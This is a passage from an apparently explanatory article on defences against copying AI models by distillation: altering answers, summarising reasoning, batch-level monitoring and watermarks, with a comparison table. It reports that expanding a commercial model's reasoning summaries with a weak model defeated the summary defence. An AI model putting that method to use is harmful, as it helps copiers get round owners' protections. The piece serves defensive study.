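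The defence worked with Llama. Students trained on altered answers scored lower than the one that skipped distillation, so the copier would have done better not to train on the answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher, but the copier is worse off either way, and the paper's title is too strong for this result. The harm to honest customers is a better argument against the method, because the student got noticeably worse only when the teacher lost at least 10 per cent of its accuracy.

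The evidence against summaries is stronger. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak open model expand the summaries and final answers into approximate reasoning, then trained the Llama student on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well on the harder problems as one trained on the full reasoning, whether the teacher was an open model or one of two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Training on the weak model's own reasoning, without the summaries, gave no benefit, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. The researchers reported the results to the companies before publishing.

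All of this work was on mathematics, and no student model that went through both stages had more than three billion weights. A copier training a far larger model to write software might get different results. Still, the proposed explanation for the failure doesn't depend on size. A researcher who asks for the steps of a proof needs the same steps that would teach a student model, so removing them harms both.

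An owner can accept withholding answers from honest users if the restriction covers only a narrow field. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and this reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to distil those skills. The block also denies answers to honest security specialists.

For general use, Javaheri and colleagues recommend work on "batch-level" defences, which judge a set of related queries together and could stop a campaign while it is running. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a copier uses many accounts in different places. Khilar's experiments, published a month later, illustrate this difficulty.

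### When protections interfere with each other

An owner might want to combine several of these measures with a watermark, but protections that work separately can weaken each other. Szyller and Asokan combined a trigger set with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist pictures altered to fool it. On CIFAR-10, a network with adversarial training alone classified 82 per cent of the altered pictures correctly. Adding the trigger set reduced this to 65 per cent, although the watermark was as strong as before. Training on the trigger pictures separately, without the adversarial method, raised the figure only to 69 per cent.

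This clash matters for private use because a watermark that helps the owner catch public copies could make the original easier to fool with pictures that someone designed using a hidden copy.

Another protection can also weaken the watermark. In Szyller and Asokan's tests on CIFAR-10, differentially private training cut the share of trigger pictures that received their planted labels from 97 to 12 per cent, close to chance. They tested only pairs of protections, and an owner who used three or four would have many more combinations to check.

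### The measures compared

| Measure | When it acts | Effect on a public copy | Effect on a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights | Before copying | Can prevent a direct copy, but not a surrogate | Same |
| Monitoring queries | During extraction | Can stop it early or push the copier towards less useful queries | Same |
| Proof of work | During extraction | Raises the cost, mainly for copiers without suitable data | Same |
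| Altering answers | During extraction | Can make the surrogate worse, though later training may repair it | Same |
| Summarising reasoning | During extraction | Makes extra work for the copier, with little lasting effect in tests | Same |
| Watermark | After copying, when someone tests the copy | Can identify it | None while it stays hidden |
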